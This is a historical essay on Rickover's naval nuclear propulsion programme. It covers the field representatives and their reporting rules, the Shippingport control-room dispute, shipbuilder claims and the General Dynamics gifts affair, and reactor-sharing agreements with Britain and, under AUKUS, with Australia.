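The first Los Angeles submarine entered service in November 1976. In 1986 The Christian Science Monitor's *War beneath the surface* reported that Soviet submarines were faster and could dive deeper in nearly all independent comparisons, while American ones were generally quieter. That supports the critics on speed and depth. Quietness may well matter most, because a submarine that hears its enemy first can choose whether to fight, but the two fleets never fought a war that would have tested this.

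### How much Rickover controlled

Historians still disagree about how far Rickover was responsible for the submarines' faults. In *Cold War Submarines* (2004), Norman Polmar and Kenneth Moore criticized his influence. Friedman, in *A Further Comment on Cold War Submarines*, denies both that Rickover had an "iron grip" on submarine design and that American submarines were inferior. A reply published by the Naval Submarine League argues that Rickover's influence was far from subtle, especially after the Thresher sank in 1963.

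According to Duncan, Rickover was formally responsible for the whole propulsion plant in the first ship to use a new reactor, but in later ships only for the reactor and its associated systems. The size of the plant still limited what the ship's other designers could do.

Rickover also lost arguments. A critic's list of these in The Submarine Review includes his opposition to the measures that made the Thresher class quieter and to vertical missile tubes in the Los Angeles class. The same critic says his refusal to believe that the Soviets were building titanium-hulled submarines delayed improvements to American torpedoes. Duncan agrees that Rickover accepted some quieting methods only reluctantly, but says he became a strong advocate once they had worked. Other engineers could prove him wrong about quieting because they had the authority to try it, but nobody outside his office had the same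 freedom to try a different reactor.

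## Placing government representatives in the plant

Headquarters could approve an excellent design and still get a bad reactor if a welder or an operator departed from it. Engineers in Washington could not see that happen, so Rickover stationed government representatives at the laboratories, the shipyards and some of the manufacturers. The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program still does this.

Around 1980 Rickover had 17 field offices. The two largest oversaw the laboratories. According to Duncan, the Pittsburgh office, on the same site as Bettis, had 61 civilians and 7 officers, and the Schenectady office, for Knolls, had 58 civilians and 3 officers. Together they had more than a third as many people as the Washington office. Most other field offices were much smaller. At the Norfolk shipyard, for example, the representative had five assistants, all senior technicians trained in reactor work.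 People on the sites called these representatives "NR Reps", and Beach recalls that they were also called "Rickover's spies".

### What a representative could stop

A field office usually had one section for radiation safety and another for quality control. Its staff inspected propulsion plants on ships at the pier and watched fabrication work in the shops. They paid attention to small mistakes because these could be signs of larger problems, such as unqualified workers or a badly organized yard.

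In *Statement of Admiral H. G. Rickover, USN* (1979), Rickover told a House subcommittee that specially trained inspectors examined equipment during manufacture and when it was finished. At many points, someone had to check a step independently and sign a certificate that the workers had done it properly.

The representative had to tell a contractor what was wrong but was not allowed to say how to fix it. Rickover thought that a representative who prescribed the fix took over the contractor's job and relieved him of responsibility for it. If the fix failed, the contractor could say he had only done what the government told him. But Rickover also expected the representative to get results, not just write reports, and he said the job took "God-like qualities".

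In a shipyard, the representative's strength came mainly from his access to Rickover. A yard manager who ignored him could expect a telephone call from Rickover. Duncan's description of the field offices mentions no general power for representatives to halt work on the spot. Rickover did have that power, and he told the subcommittee that he had halted work a number of times to have equipment redesigned or rebuilt, despite the cost and delay. Beach writes that Rickover would even order finished installations ripped out if he suspected a fault.

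### The weekly letter and the telephone

Each representative wrote Rickover a weekly letter and attached reports by his assistants. Rickover had rules to stop anyone from softening these reports before they reached him. The head of the field office did not know what an assistant would write about, and he saw the report only after the assistant had signed it. He could add comments under his own name or cross out a paragraph he thought trivial, but he could not change a word, and the crossed-out text had to stay legible.

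These letters dealt with a common problem in large organizations, where each layer of management makes bad news sound a little better before passing it up. An assistant who found a bad weld could be sure Rickover would read the assistant's own account of it. Rickover underlined passages, scribbled comments and sent the letters on for action. Jean Scroggins, one of his staff, tracked his questions and made sure somebody answered them. A letter that reported no problems made Rickover suspicious, since the writer might not have been looking for any.

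Representatives also had to telephone on fixed days, even if they had nothing to report. Duncan's figures for scheduled calls from field offices and contractors add up to 90 a week, from 39 people. Sometimes Rickover hung up without a word, and the office just recorded the call. Because contractors called too, Rickover could compare their version of a problem with his representative's.

Serious problems could still go unnoticed under this system. Duncan describes a series of minor problems at one site, some known to everyone involved. An investigation later found that the situation had become serious because the manager there was struggling with the work. Neither the representatives on site nor the engineers in Washington had recognized what the problems added up to. The rules ensured that Rickover got unfiltered reports, but he got a great many of them, and someone still had to see how the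 problems they described were connected.

Direct access to the director seems to have outlasted Rickover. NASA (2003) studied Naval Reactors for ideas it could use in human spaceflight and listed "quick and assured access" to the director among the office's main attributes. A Naval Reactors official helped develop and check parts of the report, so the report is not entirely independent.

### The ban on friendships

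A representative in a shipyard worked among the people he was supposed to judge. He could see for himself why a job was late, and the yard's managers could give him reasonable explanations. They could also suggest that only the people on the spot, he and they, really understood the difficulties. A representative who accepted this would start excusing delays he should have reported. Regulators use the term "capture" when an official comes to see matters as the people he oversees do, often without any bribe or conscious dishonesty.

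Rickover therefore banned representatives and their families from socializing with contractors. He forbade one officer even to dine with them, and Yang quotes his explanation that "when you do that, you become one of them". The ban covered wives because a friendship between families could make a critical report as awkward to write as a friendship between colleagues could.

The social ban was hard on families, especially in a town where the shipyard employed many of the neighbors. It also could not stop contractors from influencing representatives at work, where the two had to talk constantly. Direct reporting to Rickover probably helped as much as the ban. So did the usual career path from the field offices to senior jobs at headquarters, which gave ambitious representatives more reason to impress Washington than to please the yard.

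### The fight over the Shippingport control room

Rickover's representatives at the Shippingport power station could shut the plant down as well as report on it. He got them this authority after a three-month argument with Duquesne Light, in the last days before the station began to produce electricity.

Under its contract, Duquesne would take charge of the whole station once there was enough steam to bring the turbine up to speed and synchronize the generator with the power network's alternating current so that it could be connected. In September 1957 Lawton Geiger, who managed the Atomic Energy Commission's Pittsburgh office, objected that this was too early because nobody would yet have tested the reactor adequately at different power levels. Philip Fleger, Duquesne's chairman, resented the suggestion that his company could not be trusted. The Commission had been training his operators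 for three years, and he had recently asked how to improve their training and received no proposals.

In October an accident at the Windscale reactor in England released radioactivity into the air. British investigators partly blamed errors of judgment by the operating staff, which strengthened Rickover's case. The two sides then exchanged several versions of an agreement:

- Rickover proposed that Duquesne take over as planned, with government representatives at all the key stations to observe and advise. If the two sides could not agree on a safety question, they would shut the plant down or otherwise make it safe.
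- On November 4 Fleger proposed that Duquesne decide who should be present during the tests. As Rickover read it, the company would consult the Commission only when Duquesne and Bettis disagreed.
- On December 9 they agreed that Duquesne would shut down the plant if either side thought a question of safety had come up during the tests.
- On December 17 Rickover demanded that a government representative be present at all times, with authority to shut down the plant himself.

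The last change let a government engineer who saw a danger act on his own. Under the December 9 terms, he would have had to persuade Duquesne's operators to act.

Rickover made this demand at almost the last possible moment. On December 16 his staff found incomplete procedures and some deficiencies in the plant, and 22 people from the three organizations worked most of the night to fix them. The next night, with the turbine already up to speed, Rickover refused to let the company synchronize the generator until it accepted the new wording. Duquesne's staff feared that a representative might shut down the reactor without enough regard for the customers who needed the electricity, though they did not dispute that the Commission owned the reactor and was responsible for its safety.

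The two sides settled the matter by choosing Lieutenant Commander Donald Iselin as the first representative. He had worked at the site and had won the trust of Rickover, Duquesne and Westinghouse. Duquesne accepted his power partly because it knew and trusted him, which doesn't fit the picture of the representative as a stranger who keeps his distance. The station began supplying electricity on December 18. The arrangement grew out of a dispute about tests expected to last two weeks, but it stayed in force for the life of the contract.

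### Standing watch

By 1982 the government had eight people at Shippingport: a manager, two assistants and five duty representatives. The manager was a civilian engineer. One assistant oversaw maintenance and the other radiation controls. The duty representatives took turns in the control room so that one was always there, an average of almost 34 hours a week each before any leave.

The duty representatives were usually current or former enlisted sailors, not engineers with degrees. Each had completed the Navy's usual nuclear training and then earned an excellent record aboard a nuclear ship. Rickover interviewed them himself. The only other enlisted men he interviewed were the crew of a small research submarine. The representatives trained again at Shippingport and took an eight-hour written examination. Those who passed went to Washington for an oral examination by senior engineers, and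 Rickover signed a letter qualifying them only after that. The office periodically rechecked their proficiency.

Written instructions governed nearly everything a representative did on watch. He could leave the control room only if an approved emergency procedure required it. He had to attend briefings on the work planned for his shift, check that Duquesne used the right procedure for each operation on the reactor plant, and follow along step by step. If several operations ran at once, he watched the one that could most affect safety. Every hour he toured the control room, checked the instruments and the state of the reactor controls, and wrote down the results. He could do no other work during the watch, including updating manuals.

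The start-up of the station's last core, in August 1977, shows how slow this could be. Duquesne's operators raised a group of fuel assemblies into position for seven seconds at a time, waiting 23 seconds between lifts, and took just over four hours to reach criticality. They had to finish each step on a checklist before starting the next. Only named people could sign for a step, and they had to sign legibly and know firsthand that it was complete.

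Rickover banned first names, slang and joking in the control room because he thought casual manners led to casual operation. If an operator became informal, the representative had to report it promptly to Duquesne's shift supervisor. Rickover also had the schedules arranged so that a representative did not always work with the same operators.

The representatives did not always live up to this. Duncan mentions lapses without describing them. Rickover once sent an engineer to Shippingport to write stricter instructions, which Rickover and his aide William Wegner then made stricter still before they took effect. Rickover wanted the instructions always visible to the representative, who also had to see the whole control room. The staff eventually put them on a tripod, angled so that it did not block his view.

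### Two shutdowns in 25 years

The representatives used their power to shut down the plant only twice. On March 15, 1958, the representative on watch intervened because he thought Duquesne was cooling the reactor too quickly. Rapid cooling is a hazard because the inside of a thick steel vessel shrinks before the outside, which strains the metal. On June 10, a representative intervened because of faults in the nuclear instruments, which measure how fast the chain reaction is going, and Duquesne had to correct the faults.

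Rickover thought this record proved that a government representative was no great burden on a properly run plant. Two shutdowns in 25 years hardly disrupted the electricity supply, so the fear Duquesne's staff expressed in 1957 did not come true. But the record is much weaker evidence that the representatives kept the plant safe.

Both shutdowns came in the first six months of operation, and several explanations fit that timing. The operators were new to the station and may have got better at running it. They may also have become more careful once they saw that the representatives would use their power. Good design must have helped too, by leaving fewer chances for a dangerous mistake. The station was also out of service for some of those 25 years, including more than three years before the 1977 start-up.

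Later representatives may also have been reluctant to intervene. One man would have had to stop a power station in front of the people who ran it, and then explain himself to Rickover. But Rickover held each representative personally responsible for his watch, so failing to intervene was also risky. Duquesne's operators were also willing to stop the plant themselves. In February 1974, they felt the turbine vibrating severely and promptly shut it down, and engineers found serious damage.

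Duncan doesn't say how often representatives told the shift supervisor about a mistake and he corrected it. That count would be the best way to choose between these explanations. If it happened every week, the representatives were doing a lot of good without shutting anything down, but if it almost never happened, the operators probably needed little watching.

The watch was also more of a burden than the two shutdowns suggest. Covering one control room took several highly trained people, and Duncan reports Rickover saying that his man on watch was "no longer a human", since he could not joke, chat or let his attention wander. John McCone, the Commission's chairman, visited Shippingport in September 1958 and admired what he saw, but thought the program's methods too elaborate and expensive for the civilian power industry to adopt.

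Some of Rickover's engineers believed that he sometimes overstated the importance of the representatives. They gave most of the credit for Shippingport's record to the people who had designed and built the plant. Rickover replied that one incompetent person could wreck even a well-designed plant. This is true, but it does not show that the representative watching the operators mattered more than the operators' training.

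In his 1979 statement, Rickover warned against this kind of overemphasis. He described an admiral with unreliable ships who had asked him for a copy of a single procedure, hoping it would solve the problem, but it hadn't. Rickover said that every part of the program depended on the others, and that picking out one as the key would not work. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took a similarly broad view when it reviewed Shippingport's last core in 1976. It found that the station could run without undue risk to the public, provided that Naval Reactors kept rigid control of the reactor's design, construction and operation and of operator training.

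## Policing shipbuilders' costs, and the gifts affair

A government representative who found a bad weld could report it to Rickover, but he could not decide who would pay to redo it. This mattered less at the laboratories, because the government repaid the contractor's allowable costs. But a shipyard agreed to a price before building began and could lose a lot of money if the ship cost more. In 1976 Electric Boat and Newport News, the two yards that built nuclear submarines, asked the Navy for more than $1.4 billion on top of their contract prices. Rickover thought much of this was fraudulent.

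### How a claim works

In a shipbuilding claim, a yard asks for more than the contract price because, it says, the government caused the extra cost. Elmer Staats headed the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal spending for Congress. Staats (1977), in *Shipbuilders' Claims*, describes four main grounds for a claim:

- A formal change is a written order to do something different from the original contract.
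- A constructive change has the same effect without a written order. For example, an official might insist on work that the contract did not require.
- Delay means that the government made the ship late, so the yard had to pay for overhead, security and other continuing costs for longer.
- Disruption means that a change in one part of the ship made other work less efficient, even though that other work had not changed.

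Disruption caused the most trouble because no timesheet records it. If the Navy orders a pipe moved, the yard can count the hours spent moving it, but not the hours electricians lost working around the pipefitters. On one claim, Newport News engineers judged whether disruption in each period was slight, moderate or severe. A rating of "moderate" added 3 to 6 minutes to every planned hour, or 50,000 to 100,000 hours for every million planned. The Navy accepted the method as reasonable.

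Yards also caused delays themselves, through bad planning or a shortage of skilled workers, and they had to show which costs were the government's fault. Staats examined four claims and found two partly overstated. Avondale Shipyards had claimed for 1.6 million more hours than it had recorded on the whole program. The yards rejected his findings, and Avondale said it had told the Navy about the excess. Yards were reluctant to hand over more records, possibly because they thought the Navy was asking them to help disprove their own claims.

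The Navy settled the four claims for 46 percent of what the yards had asked for. Staats warned that a gap like this does not prove wrongdoing. About a sixth of the settlement went beyond what the Navy's engineers and auditors could justify, but the Navy paid it because a court or appeals board might have awarded it.

### Who ordered the change?

Rickover's control of reactor design made it harder to settle who was to blame. Headquarters set the standards and could reject work, while the yard had to meet the price and the schedule. When an inspector rejected a component, the Navy could say he was only enforcing the contract, so the yard should pay. The yard could answer that he wanted something better than the contract required, so his demand was a constructive change. Both sides might be sincere, especially if the original plans had not specified the detail.

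If Rickover ordered a finished installation torn out because he suspected a fault, and there was none, the yard could fairly argue that it should not bear the cost. The rule that representatives must not tell a contractor how to fix a fault probably helped limit claims against the government, since a yard that followed government instructions could try to bill for the work.

But Rickover's methods cannot have been the main cause of the claims problem. All four of Staats's claims concerned ships without reactors, such as destroyer escorts and ammunition ships. By January 1977 the Navy had a $2.48 billion backlog of claims. The published totals for nuclear ships cover the whole ship, so they do not show how much of the trouble came from the reactor plant.

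### The disputes of the 1970s

The three largest disputes ended as follows.

| Yard | Ships | Amount at issue | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newport News | 7 submarines, 5 cruisers and 2 carriers, all nuclear | $894 million claimed | Navy paid about $208 million |
| Electric Boat | 18 nuclear attack submarines | $843 million expected loss, with $544 million formally claimed | Navy paid $484 million plus part of later overruns, and the company absorbed $359 million |
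| Ingalls | 5 assault ships and 30 destroyers, none nuclear | $647 million expected loss | Company absorbed $200 million |

Newport News had already clashed with the Navy over one nuclear cruiser. In January 1975 the Navy used an option in an existing contract to order the ship. According to GAO, the company argued, among other things, that the option was too indefinite to enforce. The company suspended work that August, and the government sued four days later.

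The company's big claim followed in March 1976. It filled 64 volumes and listed 264 items, including the cost of losing employees whom the Navy had recruited. Rickover told a congressional committee in June that the claims were greatly exaggerated and unsupported. A former Newport News employee testified that the company had known about or ordered the use of inflated figures. The Navy's claims board later marked 47 items as possibly fraudulent and sent the matter to the Justice Department.

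The investigation lasted five and a half years and ended without charges. GAO's *Information On Three Investigations By The Department Of Justice Into Navy Shipbuilding* (1985) describes confusion over who was in charge and three months when nobody worked on the case. The head of the Justice Department's fraud section concluded that only four of the items reviewed seemed to contain false claims or statements, and that the company had an adequate legal defense on each. Federal prosecutors in Virginia disagreed and thought they could quickly draft a conspiracy indictment. The lack of charges does little to clear the company, but four doubtful items fall far short of proving Rickover's broader accusation.

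Electric Boat, a division of General Dynamics, won contracts for 18 Los Angeles-class submarines between 1971 and 1973. By 1976 the work was late and hundreds of millions of dollars over budget. According to the Congressional Research Service's *General Dynamics Corp* (1985), a chronology based on press accounts, both sides admitted some of the blame. The Navy mainly blamed the yard's managers. Electric Boat said the Navy had supplied plans without enough detail and then ordered many design changes after construction began.

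Electric Boat claimed $544 million in December 1976 and a year later talked of raising the total to $843 million. The higher figure equaled the entire loss it expected on the contracts, according to GAO's *The Navy's 1978 Shipbuilding Claims Settlement With General Dynamics Corporation* (1985). Claiming all of it would have implied that none of the loss was the yard's fault, which is hard to reconcile with the company's own admission.

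In March 1978 General Dynamics gave 30 days' notice that it would stop work on the submarines. The Navy could not easily move them, because the only other yard that built nuclear submarines was in a dispute of its own. In June the two sides agreed that the contracts entitled Electric Boat to $125 million, and they split the remaining $718 million equally. The Navy paid its half under Public Law 85-804, an emergency power to change contracts to aid national defense. It used the same law that month to settle with Ingalls. GAO's *Two Navy Ship Contracts Modified by Public Law 85-804* attributes the delays at Ingalls to both the Navy and the yard's parent company, Litton.

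The Navy also agreed to share Electric Boat's later overruns and inflation, which came to about $158 million. The Congressional Research Service includes this amount and concludes that the Navy paid about three-quarters of the $843 million. But that money went toward costs beyond the original dispute, and without it the Navy paid 57 percent.

### Was it fraud?

Rickover bitterly opposed the settlement with Electric Boat. He had written to his superiors about possible fraud and testified about it to Congress in December 1977. He thought the yards deliberately bid too low to win contracts and then used claims to raise the price.

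Staff of Congress's Joint Economic Committee later found some support for this. In 1985 one of them, Richard Kaufman, reported that General Dynamics had hidden overruns on its first seven submarines when it bid for the next eleven. He wrote that the company had "in effect" kept two sets of records. General Dynamics said it had bid honestly, and its chief financial officer attributed the differences to people using different assumptions.

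General Dynamics could also point to its losses. GAO's *Navy Contracting* (1986) reports that the company had written off $487.9 million on the two contracts since the settlement. If it had planned from the start to recover its costs through claims, the plan went badly. But the losses do not prove that the original bids were honest, because the company may have hoped to recover more.

Justice Department lawyers and the FBI recommended indicting the company and two of its top officials. Their superiors overruled them, and the department closed the case in December 1981. Stephen Trott, a senior official there, later said that some of the claims rested on "inventive and farfetched theories", but he saw no clear evidence of an intent to defraud. That seems reasonable given the evidence the department had then. Nobody can measure disruption exactly, so a prosecutor would struggle to prove that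 a high estimate was a lie. The department reopened the case in 1984 after receiving new information from P. Takis Veliotis, a former head of Electric Boat.

### The faulty welds

Veliotis was still running the yard when the next quarrel began. In March 1981 Vice Admiral Earl Fowler, the Navy's head of shipbuilding, told a congressional subcommittee that bad welds and inferior steel had seriously delayed the submarines. Time's *General Dynamics Under Fire* reported that workers had left out critical welds and faked reports to hide it. The company's own inspectors discovered this, and the yard had to recheck every weld and spend about $100 million on repairs. Rickover's representatives were responsible for the reactor plant, not the whole ship, so this was not necessarily their failure.

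Veliotis admitted several problems but blamed the construction delays on Navy designers, Navy inspectors and Navy-supplied equipment. He also said the yard would ask the Navy to pay for the weld repairs. Navy contracts had made the government the shipyards' insurer for about 40 years, which he said had saved the government hundreds of millions of dollars in premiums. He believed this insurance covered the yard's own faulty work. The Navy replied that the insurance did not cover such work, even if a commercial policy would have.

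Electric Boat tried to charge the Navy for the yard's own bad welds, filing a first claim, for $18.9 million, on the submarine Bremerton. Navy Secretary John Lehman called the claim "preposterous" but, according to Time, also found that the company had a strong legal case. That case was never tested in court. Lehman refused to award the yard its next missile submarine until the company dropped the claim. The company set it aside the next day and formally abandoned it in February 1982. Lehman later admitted that he had also demanded Veliotis's replacement as a condition of more work.

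In The Christian Science Monitor's *Rickover says sub yards gouging US on overruns* (1981), Rickover called for more drastic measures, including laws to block overrun claims and let the Navy build its own submarines. He also urged Congress to consider buying essential shipyards and paying contractors to manage them, much as the government did at Bettis and Knolls. This arrangement would have removed the reward for bidding low, but the government would have had to pay for every overrun, including those caused by bad management.

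Congress did not buy the yards. Rickover could reject a yard's work on the reactor plant, but other officials decided what the Navy would pay for that work. Those officials had to worry about lawsuits, halts in work and the shortage of other builders.

### Earrings, fruit knives and fresh fish

Veliotis left for Greece in May 1983 and resigned from General Dynamics soon afterward. That September a grand jury indicted him and others over $2.7 million in kickbacks from a subcontractor at another of the company's yards. Hoping for a deal with the government, he then offered it documents and tapes of secretly recorded telephone calls. In April 1984 he reportedly talked to investigators for a House subcommittee under John Dingell. By midsummer the subcommittee had evidence that General Dynamics had given Rickover $1,125 worth of jewelry and recorded it as ten retirement watches.

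Rickover admitted taking gifts, and in February 1985 General Dynamics' chairman, David Lewis, admitted the gift of jewelry. The finding about the gifts therefore does not depend on the word of Veliotis, who was a poor witness. He was a fugitive, the company was suing him, and he and Rickover had often been at odds.

In May 1985 Lehman announced the results of an investigation by the Navy's Gratuities Board. It had found that General Dynamics gave Rickover gifts worth $67,628.33 between 1961 and 1977, an average of about $4,000 a year. He had encouraged or even demanded many of them. Time's *Fresh Fish for Rickover* puts the total in the Navy's published report slightly higher, at $68,703, and lists some of the items:

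- diamond earrings and a jade pendant, the $1,125 of jewelry;
- $1,871 for cleaning his suits;
- $16,200 for 504 chauffeured trips;
- about $12,000 for food and other comforts, including 30 to 50 pounds of fresh fish at each submarine launching.

Rickover once admired a horn-handled fruit knife at Electric Boat and said he would like a dozen. According to Time's *Overrun Silent, Overrun Deep*, the company had a laboratory identify the horn, which came from a rare Asian buffalo, and then made him twelve knives.

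Lehman fined the company $676,283, ten times the value of the gifts and the most the law allowed. The company had done about $6 billion of business with the Pentagon the year before, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Freezes Contracts at General Dynamics* (1985). Lehman also canceled two contracts worth $22.5 million and froze new ones at two divisions, including Electric Boat, until the company adopted a code of ethics and resolved a separate dispute over its expense billing. Dingell and Senator William Proxmire thought this was far too lenient. Rickover received a letter of censure, which carried no punishment. The time limit for any criminal charges had passed.

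Rickover said his conscience was clear. "I took," he told the television program 60 Minutes. "So did others." He said the real question was whether he had ever favored a contractor, and the Gratuities Board found no evidence that he had. Lehman called him "always rigorous" and very tough in negotiations with General Dynamics, a description consistent with Rickover's repeated accusations of fraud against the company.

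This is a good answer to a charge of bribery, but the gifts were wrong for other reasons. A company that depends on an official's approval cannot easily refuse when he asks for something. Rickover also said he had given most of the gifts to members of Congress and their wives. He seems to have thought this made things better, but Congress was the main source of his power, so the companies he oversaw were in effect helping him keep its support. General Electric and Westinghouse, which ran his laboratories, also gave him gifts, according to Time.

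Some of Rickover's admirers have passed over the affair. In a foreword to Duncan's book written after the censure, Beach claimed that Rickover allowed himself no "personal, financial, or extracurricular excess of any kind". *Hyman Rickover and the Legacy of Naval Nuclear Propulsion* (Williams 2026) praises the "culture of personal accountability" Rickover created and does not mention the gifts. Williams heads the National Nuclear Security Administration, the parent agency of Naval Reactors.

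Rickover banned socializing with contractors but did not apply the reasoning behind the ban to himself, and nobody made him do so. Other officials could overrule him on the price of a submarine, but the representatives who monitored the shipyards sent their reports to him. The gifts became public more than two years after he retired, when a fugitive executive had a reason to disclose them.

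## Sharing the technology with Britain and Australia

Rickover had a large say in which foreign governments could have American submarine reactors. Any ally that wanted the technology had to get it from his laboratories and contractors, and Congress, which could block a transfer, trusted his judgment. The United States has agreed to supply complete propulsion plants to only two countries, Britain in 1958 and Australia in 2024.

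### The sale to Britain

In December 1957, two months after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles offered to help NATO allies develop submarine reactors. According to Duncan, nobody had told Rickover about the offer. It went beyond existing law, which let the government share some information about submarine reactors but not transfer the reactors or their fuel.

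Rickover told a congressional subcommittee in February 1958 that the United States should be cautious about sharing the technology until it was certain the Soviets had nuclear submarines of their own. He argued that the more countries had the technology, the more likely the Soviets were to get it. Congress changed the law to allow sharing anyway, but it required the president to find that each agreement posed no "unreasonable risk", and it kept the right to block any agreement. President Eisenhower signed the change on July 2, and the United States and Britain signed their agreement the next day.

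Britain needed the help because its own project had stalled. Jones (2021), in *United Kingdom Submarine Nuclear Propulsion*, blames this partly on a shortage of highly enriched uranium, which Britain was saving for weapons. British engineers had to design a gas-cooled reactor around less enriched fuel, and its core was 18 feet across, compared with the roughly 6 feet they believed the American core measured. The planned submarine grew from 2,500 tons to more than 4,000, and the Admiralty shelved it in 1952.

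The 1958 agreement, printed in the United Nations' *Agreement for co-operation on the uses of atomic energy* (1959), let an American company sell Britain "one complete submarine nuclear propulsion plant". Britain could also buy replacement cores for ten years. More importantly, it would receive the classified information it needed to design, manufacture and operate such a plant. In return it accepted some strict conditions:

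- Britain had to cover the American government for any damage the plant caused after leaving the United States, even if the fault lay in the American design.
- The United States did not guarantee that the plant or the information was suitable for any particular use.
- Britain could not pass any of it to another country without American consent.
- If British engineers invented something based on the plant, the United States generally got the American patent rights.

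Rickover first offered Britain an older type of reactor plant. Lord Mountbatten, the head of the Royal Navy, pressed for something better, and Britain got the S5W, the newest American submarine reactor. Rickover reportedly insisted that the sale be a commercial contract between Westinghouse and Rolls-Royce, which kept British engineers from taking up his staff's time. HMS Dreadnought entered service in 1963 with British weapons and sonar forward and American machinery aft, in what the crew called the "American Sector".

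Rolls-Royce used what it had learned to develop a British reactor plant, which first went to sea in HMS Valiant in 1966. Jones writes that Britain and the United States then did not cooperate on propulsion until the mid-1990s, when their navies began exchanging senior officers. The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program traces its British partnership to 1958 without mentioning this gap. The gap is good evidence that the sale worked as intended. Of the 32 nuclear submarines Britain had built by 2021, 31 had Rolls-Royce reactors, and for about three decades British officials had to judge those designs without American help.

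Britain still could not sell what it had developed from American technology without American consent. In 1987 Canada announced that it wanted a fleet of nuclear submarines, and Britain offered its Trafalgar class. Many in the US Navy opposed giving consent. President Reagan was willing to support the sale, but Canada dropped the plan in 1989 because of the cost.

Britain has since moved closer to the American program again. The 1958 agreement covered a single propulsion plant, but a 2014 amendment, published by the UK Government, widened it to plants, parts, cores and fuel in general, still on terms acceptable to the United States. PWR3, the reactor for Britain's next missile submarines, draws on an American design.

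### Kennedy and the shared submarines

NATO came closest to putting nuclear submarines under several governments with a plan for a "multilateral force". In 1960 Robert Bowie, a Harvard professor advising the State Department, proposed a fleet of submarines armed with Polaris nuclear missiles. The allies would own the fleet together, and each crew would come from several countries so that no country could seize a submarine. President Eisenhower was enthusiastic and Kennedy was more doubtful, but the plan revived after Kennedy agreed to sell Polaris missiles to Britain in December 1962.

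Rickover went to see Kennedy on February 11, 1963, after warning a few close associates that he might lose his job. He told the president that differences in language and background would make accidents more likely, though mixed crews could be made to work if necessary. His main objection was that the force could not keep the technology secret. Two days later Kennedy's negotiators had new instructions to favor surface ships. Admiral George Anderson had also said that the Atomic Energy Commission would probably not let foreign sailors train on the prototypes, because secret research was done on them too.

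The Navy then tried a mixed crew on the Claude V. Ricketts, a destroyer without a reactor. For about 18 months, half the crew was American and the rest came from five other countries. Officers from the participating navies called the trial a success, and the ship did well in fleet exercises. But the foreign sailors' English stopped improving after a while, and in some emergencies others had to push aside foreign sailors who could not make themselves understood. Rickover was probably right that this would be intolerable in a submarine. The trial had little bearing on whether several governments could approve a reactor design together, since engineers have more time than a crew in an emergency and can work in a common language.

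Rickover was willing to share some nuclear technology. On a trip to Moscow with Vice President Nixon in 1959, he offered the Soviets information on American land reactors, including those that made material for bombs, in exchange for the Soviet equivalents. The Navy's reactors were about the only ones he held back. The Soviets did not accept.

### What Australia may and may not do

In September 2021 Australia, Britain and the United States announced AUKUS, a security partnership whose first project is to give Australia nuclear-powered submarines without nuclear weapons. Their first agreement took effect in February 2022 and appears in the UK Government's *UK Australia USA Agreement Exchange Naval Nuclear Propulsion Information* (2024). It let them exchange the information needed to design, build, operate, regulate and dispose of naval reactors, but it did not cover hardware. Security and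 Defence PLuS's *Exchange of Naval Nuclear Propulsion Information Agreement* (2022) notes that each country may share its own information with outsiders, but not information from its partners.

In March 2023 the three leaders set out a three-phase plan. American and British submarines would first operate from HMAS Stirling, a naval base in Western Australia, while Australians learned to maintain them. In the early 2030s the United States would start selling Australia at least three Virginia-class submarines. Britain and Australia would then build a new class, SSN-AUKUS, from a British design with American reactor technology. Britain expects its first in the late 2030s, and Australia expects its first in the early 2040s.

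Selling the reactors required another agreement, which the three governments signed in August 2024 and which took effect in January 2025. Under the UK Government's *Agreement for cooperation related to Naval Nuclear Propulsion* (2024), Australia will receive its reactor fuel inside "complete, welded Power Units". It may not enrich uranium, make fuel or reprocess spent fuel for naval propulsion, and it needs written consent from both suppliers to alter the nuclear material. A Virginia-class core should last the submarine's whole life, so Australia should never have to open the unit.

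These limits are meant to stop Australia from using the fuel to make a bomb. Highly enriched uranium can be used in nuclear weapons, which Australia has promised never to acquire. Before it receives any nuclear material, Australia must also agree with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, on how to account for fuel aboard a warship. If Australia seriously breaches its nonproliferation commitments, the suppliers can demand the return of everything they provided.

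Australia must also dispose of the spent fuel and radioactive waste, and indemnify the suppliers against nuclear claims. The main exception to the indemnity is that it does not cover a used American submarine's years before the transfer.

### Training, and who certifies safety

By copying American training, Australia can pick up habits that would be hard to learn from a manual. Australian sailors attend the same American schools as US crews and then serve aboard American submarines. The first three Australian officers finished their reactor training in Charleston in January 2024. American shipyards are due to train Australian workers for major overhauls. Seapower Magazine's *Royal Australian Navy divers train at Pearl Harbor* (2026) describes divers learning to work inside a submarine's flooded ballast tanks, in spaces narrower than their shoulders.

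Naval Reactors and a new Australian regulator divide responsibility for safety. Naval Reactors approved the Virginia-class plant long before Australia ordered one, and Australia will buy that design unchanged. The Australian regulator, which began work in November 2025, licenses nuclear submarine work on the Australian side. Critics object that it answers to the defense minister, who is also responsible for acquiring the submarines. The government replies that the regulator is outside the military chain of command.

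Australia's regulator also has to learn much of its job from the supplier. Naval Reactors says it will help Australia develop its "regulatory capabilities", much as Bettis teaches the headquarters engineers who will later judge its work. Headquarters can order Bettis to change a design, but nothing in the 2024 agreement gives Australia a similar power over Naval Reactors. The agreement still makes Australia responsible for how it uses the equipment, and the suppliers do not guarantee that the equipment is suitable.

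### AUKUS in late 2026

The Pentagon began a review of AUKUS in June 2025, partly because of doubts that the United States could spare the submarines. American yards were building just over one Virginia-class submarine a year, while the Navy wanted more than two to meet its own needs and the sales to Australia. The review ended that December in favor of going ahead with AUKUS, but the Pentagon did not publish it.

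Kent (2026), in *U.S. Commits to Sale of 3 In-Service Virginia Nuclear Subs to Australia*, reported that Australia would now get three used submarines instead of the two used and one new previously planned. Richard Marles, the Australian defense minister, said this would keep the navy from having to run too many different types of submarine. Because all three are used, each will arrive with part of its fuel spent, and Australia has no right to refuel it.

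In October the partners chose USS Colorado as the first American submarine for the rotating force at HMAS Stirling. UA.News' *Rear Adm. Cavano* reports that it should return to begin that role at the end of 2027. Naval Today's *Australia receives first Virginia-class submarine training systems under AUKUS* (2026) reports that training equipment reached the base in November. The main item is a simulator for steering and diving, so it does not replace the American reactor schools. Marles said in October that the first sale was on track for around 2030, according to The Straits Times' *AUKUS on track for Australia nuclear-powered subs in early 2030s*, but UA.News gives 2032.

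### South Korea

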